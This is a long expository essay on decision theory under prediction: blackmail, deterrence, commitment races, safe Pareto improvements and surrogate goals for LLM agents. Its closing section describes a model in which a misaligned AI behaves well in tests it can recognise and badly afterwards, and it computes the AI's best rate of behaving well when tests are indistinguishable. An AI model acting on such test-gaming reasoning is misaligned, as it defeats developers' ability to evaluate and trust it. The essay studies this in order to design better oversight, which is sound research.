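EDT agents are also vulnerable to a scheme that involves no threat of harm. In XOR Blackmail, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor, whom we can take to be infallible, finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she would refuse. The letter explains this rule. (In logic, "XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true.)

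| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. She pays because paying is the better news.

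But her payment doesn't protect the house. If the probability of termites is *t*, an agent who would refuse loses $1,000,000 × *t* on average, and an agent who would pay loses another $1,000 × (1 − *t*) on top of that. In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, the stock-market agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million. An agent that refuses loses $0.6 million on average, while one that pays loses $100.2 million.

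CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A CDT agent reasons that the letter has already come and any termites are already there, so paying would only cost her $1,000. An FDT agent recognises that her decision function affects whether she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. If her function returned "pay", she would receive letters when her house was sound and lose $1,000 each time.

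Suppose both agents have received the letter, have refused to pay and do have termites. If the CDT agent is asked what would have happened if she had paid, she answers that she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that she would never have received the letter.

In the smoking lesion problem, an EDT agent who already knows her own inclinations can smoke, because smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, self-knowledge does not help in XOR Blackmail, where an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly and already expects to pay. She would commit to refusing if she could do so before any letter arrived, because neither policy would then be evidence about termites.

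David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but they don't think Newcomb's problem shows this, since FDT also recommends one-boxing and does not manage the news. They think XOR Blackmail supports the charge, and they offer another case that they consider stronger because it needs no outside predictor.

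Isaacs and Levinstein describe a prisoner whose captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with 90% probability if they are going to torture him and 10% if they are not. Otherwise it flashes green. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. He forgets the first round before the second, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. If he is disposed to pay, a red light is weaker evidence of torture, because he may have caused it by paying in the first round. An EDT agent therefore pays, although the coin has already landed. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument fails on one disputed view of how people should update their beliefs when they may have lost memories.

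### Threateners whom refusal does not deter

Refusing to pay deters a blackmailer only if he predicts whether his target would refuse and bases his decision to threaten on that prediction. Omnizoid, a pseudonymous critic of FDT, imagined a blackmailer who will reveal an agent's most embarrassing secrets unless she pays him $1. The chance that he threatens someone who would refuse is only one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Omnizoid thinks it would be crazy for her not to pay.

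Heighn replied in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* that whether to pay depends on why the blackmailer meets so few refusals. If he predicts what each person would do and leaves refusers alone, the agent should refuse. If he instead threatens everyone, in a population where almost everyone pays, refusing does not make a threat less likely (*e* equals *a* in the condition above), and Heighn agrees that an FDT agent pays.

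Blackmailers who predict badly cause a similar problem. At the stakes of Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer who knows his forecasts are poor should not threaten anyone unless nearly everybody pays. An overconfident blackmailer will threaten many people who would refuse, and an FDT agent should pay him if his rate of mistaken threats is above 0.1%.

The blackmailer's threshold also assumes he dislikes carrying out the threat. If he enjoys it enough to outweigh the cost, *C* is negative, and he gains from threatening people even if they never pay. Some critics on web forums conclude that FDT agents are still open to blackmail, because someone could change his own values so that he wants to see FDT agents lose. He would then get their money if they paid and enjoy their suffering if they refused.

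Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) reply that the agent should consider how the blackmailer came to have these values. If he adopted them to extract payment, he did so because he expected her to pay, and being someone who refuses removes his reason to adopt them. If he had always had them, her refusal would not have changed them, so she should pay if she believes him and the price is less than the harm.

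The critics answer that someone might change his values no matter what he expected an FDT agent to do. I think they are right that FDT gives her no protection from such a person, but a CDT agent would have to pay him too. An FDT agent who is known to pay people who sincerely enjoy hurting her also gives others a reason to imitate them.

A blackmailer who cannot tell his targets apart can base his decision only on the share who refuse. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, extortion is more feasible when most people are likely to give in. In Mechanical Blackmail, threatening everyone is profitable if fewer than about 0.1% refuse. In a large population, one more refusal would hardly affect the blackmailer's decision, so an agent who thinks only about her own refusal should pay.

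An FDT agent may have more influence than this, because she also counts the refusals of everyone whose choice depends on the same function. Suppose such agents make up 1% of the population and everyone else pays. If the FDT agents also pay, the blackmailer gains $1,000 per target. If they refuse, then averaged over all targets, he gains $990 from payments and loses $10,000 from refusals, a net loss of $9,010 per target. Their refusal therefore protects everyone, including those who would have paid. It would not deter a blackmailer with costs as low as Alice's, who would stop only if more than two thirds of targets refused.

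A threatener sometimes benefits from a refusal. The post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter with twenty targets who may want one of them to resist, because punishing that one persuades the other nineteen to pay. If each would pay $1,000, he can secure $19,000, which would easily justify Alice's $500 loss, though not a loss of $1,000,000.

Targets also have reputations. A target who gives in to one threat encourages others, so paying $10,000 may end up costing her much more. This gives even a CDT agent a reason to refuse if she expects more threats, and it may explain why many people feel strongly that one should never pay blackmailers. That reason does not apply to a single threat that nobody else will hear about, and in that case FDT and CDT disagree.

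A threatener may also deliberately make himself unresponsive by committing to his threat before the target commits to refusing. The target may respond with threats of her own.

### Telling threats from offers of trade

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that blackmailers would probably leave an artificial agent alone if they believed it would never pay. But the paper also points out that blackmail is hard to define. A negotiator who won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer. Yet a barista also withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95, so an agent that refused every conditional demand would never buy anything.

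The post *extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing each outcome with the default, what happens if nobody makes a threat. In extortion, the threatener does best if the target gives in, but the target would have preferred the default. Carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than the default. In Mechanical Blackmail, the default is that the secret stays hidden, and publication costs each party $1,000,000. In a trade, a customer who refuses to pay the barista returns to the default, with her money and no coffee.

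Refusal also affects the two kinds of proposer differently. According to the lecture notes *credible commitments*, people who make threats lose something when the threat fails, while people who make promises lose something when the promise succeeds. If the target refuses, the blackmailer would therefore lose something by carrying out the threat, while the barista keeps the coffee.

But people often disagree about what the default is. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought it was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union thought countries were free to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States did in Turkey. Similarly, a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them looks like a blackmailer. If they merely happened to be in the background of another picture, he may be doing them a favour by suppressing it for a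 fee. The case is less clear if he works where such couples often meet because he needs the extra income to stay in business.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests defining the default as what a party would do if it were simply maximising its own utility. But an egoist would not normally help a stranger in an emergency, so under this definition a law that punishes him for failing to help counts as extortion. Most people still have reason to support such a law.

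An FDT agent can often decide whether to pay without defining blackmail, by asking whether she does better if others expect her to pay. Suppose a neighbour plays loud music and offers to stop for $10, and quiet is worth $30 to her. If he plays it because he loves it, he would play it whether or not he expected her to pay, so she gains $20 by paying. If he plays it only to collect the money, he would not have started if he had expected her to refuse, so she should refuse. Because the offer is the same in both cases, she has to find out why he is playing the music.

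This test does not determine what price a buyer should accept in a real trade. The post *the game theory of blackmail* argues that every trade contains a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Either side can threaten to call off the deal unless it gets better terms. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a buyer and nothing to its owner. If the buyer would accept any price below $100, an owner who can predict this will ask for $99. If she would refuse to pay more than $50, an owner who predicts this and adapts to it will ask for $50. But if he has already committed to taking no less than $80, they make no deal and lose the $100 they could have shared.

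## Deterring by threatened retaliation, and the race to commit first

Refusing to pay works against a blackmailer because he needs his target's cooperation. An attacker who takes what he wants does not need it, so the target has to deter him by threatening to retaliate. Carrying out such a threat usually only adds to the target's losses.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) imagines a superpower that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It cannot bluff, because it expects leaks or spies to expose a bluff. Retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered the attack, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. The superpower knows that if the attack came, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

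In what Kavka calls a Special Deterrent Situation, a defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people to prevent a terrible and unjust offence, and the intention would very likely prevent it. If the offence occurred anyway, retaliating would be wrong, and would do about as much harm as the offence or less. Kavka also assumes that when a disaster is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

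It follows that the defender ought to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the common view that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. Kavka explains the conflict by pointing out that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention also changes what other people do and, if it succeeds, is never carried out.

But a rational and morally good defender cannot intend to retaliate. To intend it rationally, she must see good reason to retaliate, and she has good reason only to *intend* it. She may therefore have to corrupt herself, for example through a re-education programme that makes her vengeful enough to mean her threat. Kavka suspects that we would most admire a defender who sincerely tried to corrupt herself and failed.

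He expected few real cases to meet all his conditions, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. But a bluff can't fool an accurate predictor, so agents who can predict each other would face his problem much more often.

### When a policy of retaliation pays

Let *d* now be the damage that an attack does to the defender, and *r* the further cost to her of retaliating. Let *e* be the chance that the adversary attacks even though she would retaliate, and suppose that he certainly attacks if she would not. A defender who would not retaliate loses *d*. One who would retaliate loses *d* + *r*, but only with probability *e*. Retaliation is therefore the better policy when

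*e* × (*d* + *r*) < *d*, or equivalently *e* < *d*/(*d* + *r*).

If *d* is 100 and *r* is 50, the threshold is 100/150, or two thirds.

| Chance of attack despite the policy | Average loss if she would retaliate | Loss if she would not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 15 | 100 |
| 66.7% | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 150 | 100 |

The last row describes an adversary who attacks regardless. The defender loses 100 to him under either policy, and retaliating adds another 50 to her loss without deterring him. Retaliation also fails to deter an adversary who attacks only some of the time but ignores her policy when deciding. If he attacks with probability *e* under either policy, retaliating adds *e* × *r* to her average loss.

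An FDT agent retaliates if the adversary was predicting her response and rarely errs, but not if he would have attacked anyway. After an attack, she may be unable to tell which kind of adversary she faces. Suppose some adversaries attack everyone, while the rest never attack a defender who would retaliate. Then *e* is the share who attack everyone, and at these stakes she should retaliate if it is below two thirds. She could try to spare adversaries who seem unresponsive to threats, but that would give the others a reason to seem unresponsive too.

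The threshold depends on how much the defender loses by retaliating. If she loses no more from retaliating than from the attack, the threshold is at least one half, far above the 0.1% limit on refusal in Mechanical Blackmail. If she would lose 9,900 by retaliating, she should adopt the policy only if *e* is below 1%.

### Carrying out a threat that has failed

These calculations show when an agent benefits from being someone who would retaliate. Once she has been attacked, however, she has already lost *d*, and retaliating only adds *r* to her loss. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier argued that she should retaliate anyway. MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) reconstructs his argument: forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it best serves her aims, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must be rational too.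 On Gauthier's view, a rational agent can choose the best disposition and then act on it, even when a different act would be better on that occasion.

The philosopher Mark Vorobej turned this standard against Gauthier. A retaliatory disposition is the best one to have before an attack but not after it, so an agent who always acts on the best disposition would switch after the attack, and an adversary could foresee this. Gauthier could answer that the agent should be the kind of person who sticks to a disposition once she has chosen it. MacIntosh replies that after the attack this is no longer the best kind of person to be. He still thinks retaliation can be rational, but based on her preferences rather than her disposition. If wanting to retaliate would have protected her, she should have changed her preferences before the attack, and retaliating would then serve the preferences she has.

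Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, rejected Gauthier's step from the intention to the act. Forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different actions, and Lewis judged the first right and the second wrong. Causal decision theorists can likewise say that it is right to form an intention to one-box but wrong to one-box. Lewis also thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.

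Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gave up his earlier defence after comparing threats with promises. A farmer who gets help with his harvest by promising to return it, and then keeps his word, is better off than if he had promised nothing. But if he threatens to stop maintaining a lane he shares with a neighbour unless the neighbour keeps doing his part, and the neighbour stops anyway, letting the lane decay leaves the farmer worse off than if he had never made the threat. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to honour a commitment only if doing so leaves one better off than making none.

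A policy of making threats can pass this test even though a single failed threat normally does not. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money in one price war and still gain overall, because the policy has discouraged others. The test rules out what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would harm the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could ever benefit it.

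FDT has no such limit. Suppose a defender loses 100 if she is attacked and another 9,900 if she retaliates. The adversary always attacks defenders who would not retaliate, and attacks 0.5% of those who would. Her average loss is then 50 if her policy is to retaliate and 100 if it is not, so an FDT agent adopts the policy of retaliating. If she is attacked anyway, she knowingly loses 10,000 when she could have lost 100. This advice is harder to accept than the advice to refuse to pay a blackmailer who has made a mistake, because here she inflicts the extra loss on herself.

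### A game of Chicken between predictors

Gauthier suspected that threats might be useless among fully rational people, who might respond with a policy of resisting them. But that policy can be disastrous when the other person's policy is to carry out threats. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One becomes someone who always carries out his threats, hoping to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other becomes someone who ignores threats, in order to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

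Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. The man who ignores threats had good reason to become that way, but he should still hand over the coconut. Even if his disposition had once saved his life, Parfit thinks, that would be no reason to act on it now, when doing so would get him killed.

The game of Chicken has the same structure. Each driver can dare, by driving straight on, or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

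| | Column dares | Column swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Row dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Row swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If Column dares, Row does better by swerving, which gives her 1 instead of −9. If Column swerves, Row does better by daring, which gives her 5 instead of 3. There are therefore two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

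Now suppose each driver has a policy and can predict the other's. One policy is to always dare. Another is to match the other driver, daring if he will dare and swerving if he will swerve. A third is to adapt, by predicting the other driver's policy and making the best reply to it.

| | Column always dares | Column matches | Column adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row always dares | −9, −9 | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
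| Row matches | −9, −9 | 3, 3 or −9, −9 | 3, 3 |
| Row adapts | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | Not determined |

A driver who always dares does very well against one who adapts, because the adapting driver will swerve. Matching deters an adapting driver from daring. If Row matches, an adapting Column can see that daring would lead to a crash, so he swerves and both get 3. But a driver who matches will crash into one who always dares. Two drivers who match could both swerve or both dare, since either outcome fits their policies. If both adapt, each has to predict the other's policy before settling on a reply, so neither has a settled policy to predict.

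An FDT agent swerves against an exact copy of herself because both drivers will do the same thing, and she gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. Against a driver who reasons differently, she should choose the best policy given how his policy depends on hers. If Column chooses his policy by predicting hers, she should dare and he will swerve. If he has fixed his policy and will dare whatever she does, she should swerve. When each is trying to respond to the other, FDT doesn't specify how his policy depends on hers, so it doesn't determine who yields.

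### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, a driver who learns that the other is committed to driving straight can only swerve or crash. Each driver therefore has a reason to settle on a policy before learning about the other. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls this contest a commitment race. He argues that agents who care only about consequences will bully anyone they expect to give in, and will give in to any threat they believe unless their reputation matters enough.

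The outcome depends on how much each agent knows about the other when it commits, so the agent who commits earlier does not necessarily win. Suppose Row fixed her policy for a game of Chicken years ago, after carefully predicting that Column would always dare. She will have decided to swerve, even if Column has not yet been born. If she had refused to model him, his policy could not have influenced hers, and he might have had to adapt to her instead.

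The payoffs above show how strong this temptation is. Suppose that each driver can commit to daring without looking at the other, or can wait and look. A driver who waits swerves if the other has committed, and two who wait both swerve. Let *c* be the chance that the other driver commits. Then the expected payoffs are:

Commit: −9*c* + 5(1 − *c*)

Wait: *c* + 3(1 − *c*)

Committing is better if *c*, the probability that the other agent commits, is below one sixth. If both commit with probability one sixth, neither gains by changing that probability. On average, they then crash once in 36 games and get about 2.67 each. They would do better if both always waited, since each would get 3, but then either could get 5 by committing alone.

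Agents may also come into conflict when both are trying to be fair. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two artificial agents each commit to punishing bullies heavily, but they define bullying using different formulas for a fair bargain. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the agents have 10 units to share, and the second can use no more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent 6.67 and the second 3.33, two thirds of the most each could have gained. If the first agent insists on 6.67 and the second insists on 5, their demands total 11.67 units, and each regards the other as a bully.

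Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. People seldom make devastating commitments, but he points out that a program could make one just by changing its own code. An agent that chooses all its policies in advance, as some versions of FDT recommend, makes many commitments at once. It also has to decide how long to think about game theory and other agents before choosing them.

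A forum post of April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an agent could escape the other side's influence by committing before simulating it. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Committing before simulating the other agent protects against exploitation, but it doesn't prevent the two from making incompatible commitments if the other agent does the same.

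### Conditional commitments and safe Pareto improvements

Agents could make conditional commitments that soften if the other side's commitments allow it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) describes programs that "renegotiate". Each program has a default way of playing. If both can renegotiate and their defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, they switch to one that is at least as good for both.

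The replacement has to be chosen carefully. Suppose two drivers agree to swerve whenever they would otherwise have crashed. Against a driver who dares, the other would then get 3 by daring and still get 1 by swerving, so both would always dare and get 3 each. That is better than a crash, but a driver who expects to get 5 without the agreement, because the other would swerve, has no reason to sign it.

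Tossing a coin to decide who swerves has the same problem. The toss is worth 3 on average to each driver, so anyone who expects to win without the toss will refuse it. Drivers may also pretend to expect this in order to get better terms.

In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced *safe Pareto improvements* to avoid such disputes. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the parties would have played the original game, so they don't have to agree on who would have won.

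Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken. Column has a third option, to concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0 whatever Row does. Column would never normally choose this, because swerving is always better for him. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no outcome of ordinary Chicken produces more than 6. The players sign a binding agreement to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time. What they have written then determines what they do and how much Row pays Column:

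| Written choices (Row, Column) | What the agreement requires | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | A 5/12 chance of a crash; otherwise both swerve | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | Column concedes and Row pays him 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | Column concedes and Row pays him 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | Column concedes and Row pays him 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

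Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves the players' incentives unchanged, because every difference between payoffs is halved. A player who would have dared in the original game should therefore write "dare", and neither player should change their beliefs about who will yield. Whatever those beliefs are, neither player expects to be worse off by signing. They may still both write "dare", but each then loses 2 on average instead of 9.

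The agreement relies on the extra value that conceding creates. In ordinary Chicken, the players' payoffs total 6 in every outcome except a crash, so neither can gain in those outcomes without the other losing. Their payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 must stay the same, and the crash payoff must stay at −9 to keep the incentives unchanged.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that, under mild assumptions, an outside party can make a safe improvement possible in essentially any game where the players' total payoff varies. The players create a financial contract whose value depends on what they write, and sell it to the outsider. All these schemes assume that the players can make binding agreements together before the game, and that they will play two games with the same structure in the same way. An agent that has already committed without looking may be unable to join such an agreement.

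### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* can make threats less harmful without a joint agreement. In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed giving an agent an extra goal, so that others threaten that goal instead of what its owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could have made his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

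This doesn't stop the agent from giving in, so Bob may still lose the market. But he doesn't have to work out whether Alice would have made the threat or whether his agent ought to resist. Unlike a commitment to refuse all threats, the change doesn't leave Alice worse off. However, she must believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. If it cares equally about both threats, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but that could backfire if she failed to notice the surrogate goal.

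Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond the same way to ordinary and surrogate threats. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him if he refuses, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and measured how often the model gave in.

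They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The last prompt therefore didn't include the fact that the real threat was harmless. The third method was a variant of the second that used a model trained specifically to translate the threats. The fourth was to train GPT-3.5 directly to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

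Direct training matched the responses most closely, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers also tried 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed the model's behaviour:

| Method | Approximate change in non-threat scenarios |
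|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5% |
| Direct training | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The models were older, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and some results were incomplete. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before running the test. Some models had seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the two responses match trivially, while others often gave in even to pointless threats.

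The experiment had nobody playing Alice, so it did not test whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas in practice Bob's agent might answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

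## Deterring an agent that may itself be the simulation

A CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because her choice cannot change a forecast the predictor has already made. But suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a faithful copy of her, which deliberates as she does, with the same memories and what look like the same two boxes in front of it. While deliberating, the agent cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her choice causes the forecast, which gives her a reason to take one box even under CDT.

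### One-boxing for causal reasons

Let *q* be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that she is the copy, and suppose that she cares only about how much money the original gets. If she is the copy, taking one box makes the predictor fill the opaque box, so the original gets $1,000,000 more, whatever the original then does. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better on average when

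*q* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × $1,000, or equivalently *q* > 1/1,001.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the agent's probability of being the simulation is above a threshold of just under 0.1%. If the predictor runs one copy and the agent thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the original, one-boxing gains $499,500 more on average than two-boxing. If the predictor misreads the copy's choice 1% of the time, the threshold rises only to 0.102%.

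The argument works even if the agent is unsure that a copy exists. Suppose the predictor runs one with probability *s* and otherwise works from notes. If the agent treats every possible instance of herself alike, weighted by its chance of existing, then *q*, her probability of being the copy, is *s*/(1 + *s*), and she takes one box when *s* is above 0.1%. If she instead assigns probability *s* to the case with a copy and splits it evenly between the two instances, *q* is *s*/2, and *s* must be above about 0.2%. But if she is certain the predictor only used notes, she knows she is the original and takes both boxes. An FDT agent would still take one, provided the notes track her decision procedure.

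The same uncertainty is less reliable against blackmail. Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail forecasts perfectly by showing his letter to one copy of a CDT agent. If she expects to pay, she expects both herself and her copy to see the letter, so on seeing it she is equally likely to be either. Refusing would save the original $1,000 if she is the copy, but would cost $999,000 more than paying if she is the original, so she pays. If she expects to refuse, she knows that the original never gets a letter, so she must be the copy. She then refuses, which keeps the blackmailer from sending the original a letter. Both expectations are self-confirming, and CDT doesn't determine which one she holds. An FDT agent compares the two policies directly and refuses.

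### What the copy has to believe and want

The argument assumes that the copy's experience is indistinguishable from the original's and that the copy cares about what happens outside the simulation. Critics can reject either assumption.

If the predictor's model is not conscious, an agent who is sure that she is conscious could rule out being the model, and her *q* would be zero. One reply is that a model accurate enough to reproduce her reasoning would also reproduce the conclusion that it is conscious, so she can't use that conclusion to rule out being the model. She may answer that her evidence is the experience itself, while the model has only the corresponding words. Who is right depends on disputed theories of consciousness.

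*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) leaves that dispute open for humans but finds no similar difficulty for software. A program receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, and in principle someone can feed it the same bits in a simulation. Even if an advanced, conscious AI could always distinguish a simulation from reality, developers already test many simpler programs that cannot.

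The other objection is that a selfish copy has no stake in the outcome. If the agent wants only money that she can spend, and the predictor deletes the copy once it has chosen, the copy gets nothing either way. She should then consider only the case in which she is the original, and take both boxes. However, many agents have goals that don't depend on whether they are the copy or the original. Someone who wants the money to go to a charity would want the original to get it even if she were the copy. Kovarik and colleagues point out that the designer of an AI agent will often care only about the real world and can build the agent to do the same.

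Whoever runs the simulation can also give a selfish copy a stake in its decision by rewarding or punishing it. In a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, the villain Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender because he might be the duplicate. The blogger Rolf Nelson noted in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that Elga was not entirely comfortable with that conclusion. The threat would not work on an agent who cares only about the real world, even if that agent were the duplicate.

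### Recursive joint simulation

Two players can also use simulation to sustain cooperation. Suppose a device simulates them playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows them the result before they choose. Cooperation fails if the simulated players have no such device, because a player who has seen a simulation then knows that she is real. She gains by defecting whatever she saw, so the simulated players cannot influence her and have no reason to cooperate either.

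Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated players a device too, as well as the players they simulate, and so on. To keep the chain from going on forever, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not running another simulation each time it is used. The players at the deepest level choose first, without watching a simulation. Those one level up watch them and then choose, and so on up to the real players, who choose last. Only the real players' choices determine the payoffs. Each pair knows how many simulations are below it, but not whether another pair is watching it.

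Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection, and let *p* be the probability that the device runs a further simulation. A player who is about to choose is real with probability 1 − *p*, in which case defecting raises her payoff from 3 to 4. With probability *p* she is in a simulation that others are watching. If she defects, everyone above will defect too, and her real counterpart will get 1 instead of 3. Cooperation is therefore better when

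2*p* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1/3.

If the device refuses 1% of the time, defecting gains 0.01 on average and loses 1.98.

The threshold is the same in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each round counts *p* times as much as the one before. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds for every game. The deepest level of simulation corresponds to the first round, the level above it to the second, and so on. The real players are at the deepest level with probability 1 − *p*, one level up with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and two levels up with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). These are also the relative weights of the first three rounds, so any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both settings.

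Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to being one of several copies, but most of the competing methods give the same answer here. Players at different levels have watched different numbers of simulations by the time they choose, so no two are in the same position. The players also don't need to accept one-boxing, because they have a causal reason to cooperate, which is that someone may be watching.

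The equivalence means that a folk theorem applies here. If *p* is high enough, any feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than its guaranteed minimum can be an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is one such outcome, but so are unfair ones. For example, whenever the number of simulations they have watched is divisible by ten, one player could insist on defecting while the other cooperates. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because players have to agree to use it and would do so only if they expected to gain.

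A fixed limit on the number of simulations undermines cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the device can run at most three, players who have watched three know they are real, so they defect. Players who have watched two foresee this and defect too, and so on down to the deepest level.

The real and simulated situations also have to look the same to the agent. This is easy in one example from Kovarik and colleagues. Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does. They send programs to a trusted third party, Cecile, who can donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each program takes a list of the amounts offered in the nested simulations and returns a number. Nothing in its input shows whether its answer will determine a real donation. If the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

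### Tests that an AI cannot recognise

A developer can use the same uncertainty to restrain an AI system without threatening it. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer who doesn't know whether an AI shares her aims. If a misaligned AI can tell tests from real use, it behaves well in every test and badly afterwards, so the tests don't reveal that it is misaligned. To prevent this, the developer in the model erases the AI's memory between tests and makes each test look like the real task.

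Suppose a misaligned AI gains 3 if the developer deploys it and it behaves badly, loses 1 if she deploys it and it behaves well, and gets 0 if she never deploys it. She deploys it only if it behaves well in all *N* tests. Because it cannot tell the occasions apart, it has to behave well with the same probability *g* on each of them. Its expected payoff is

*g*^*N* × [3(1 − *g*) − *g*],

which is highest when *g* = 3*N*/(4(*N* + 1)).

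| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well on each occasion | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 2.2% |

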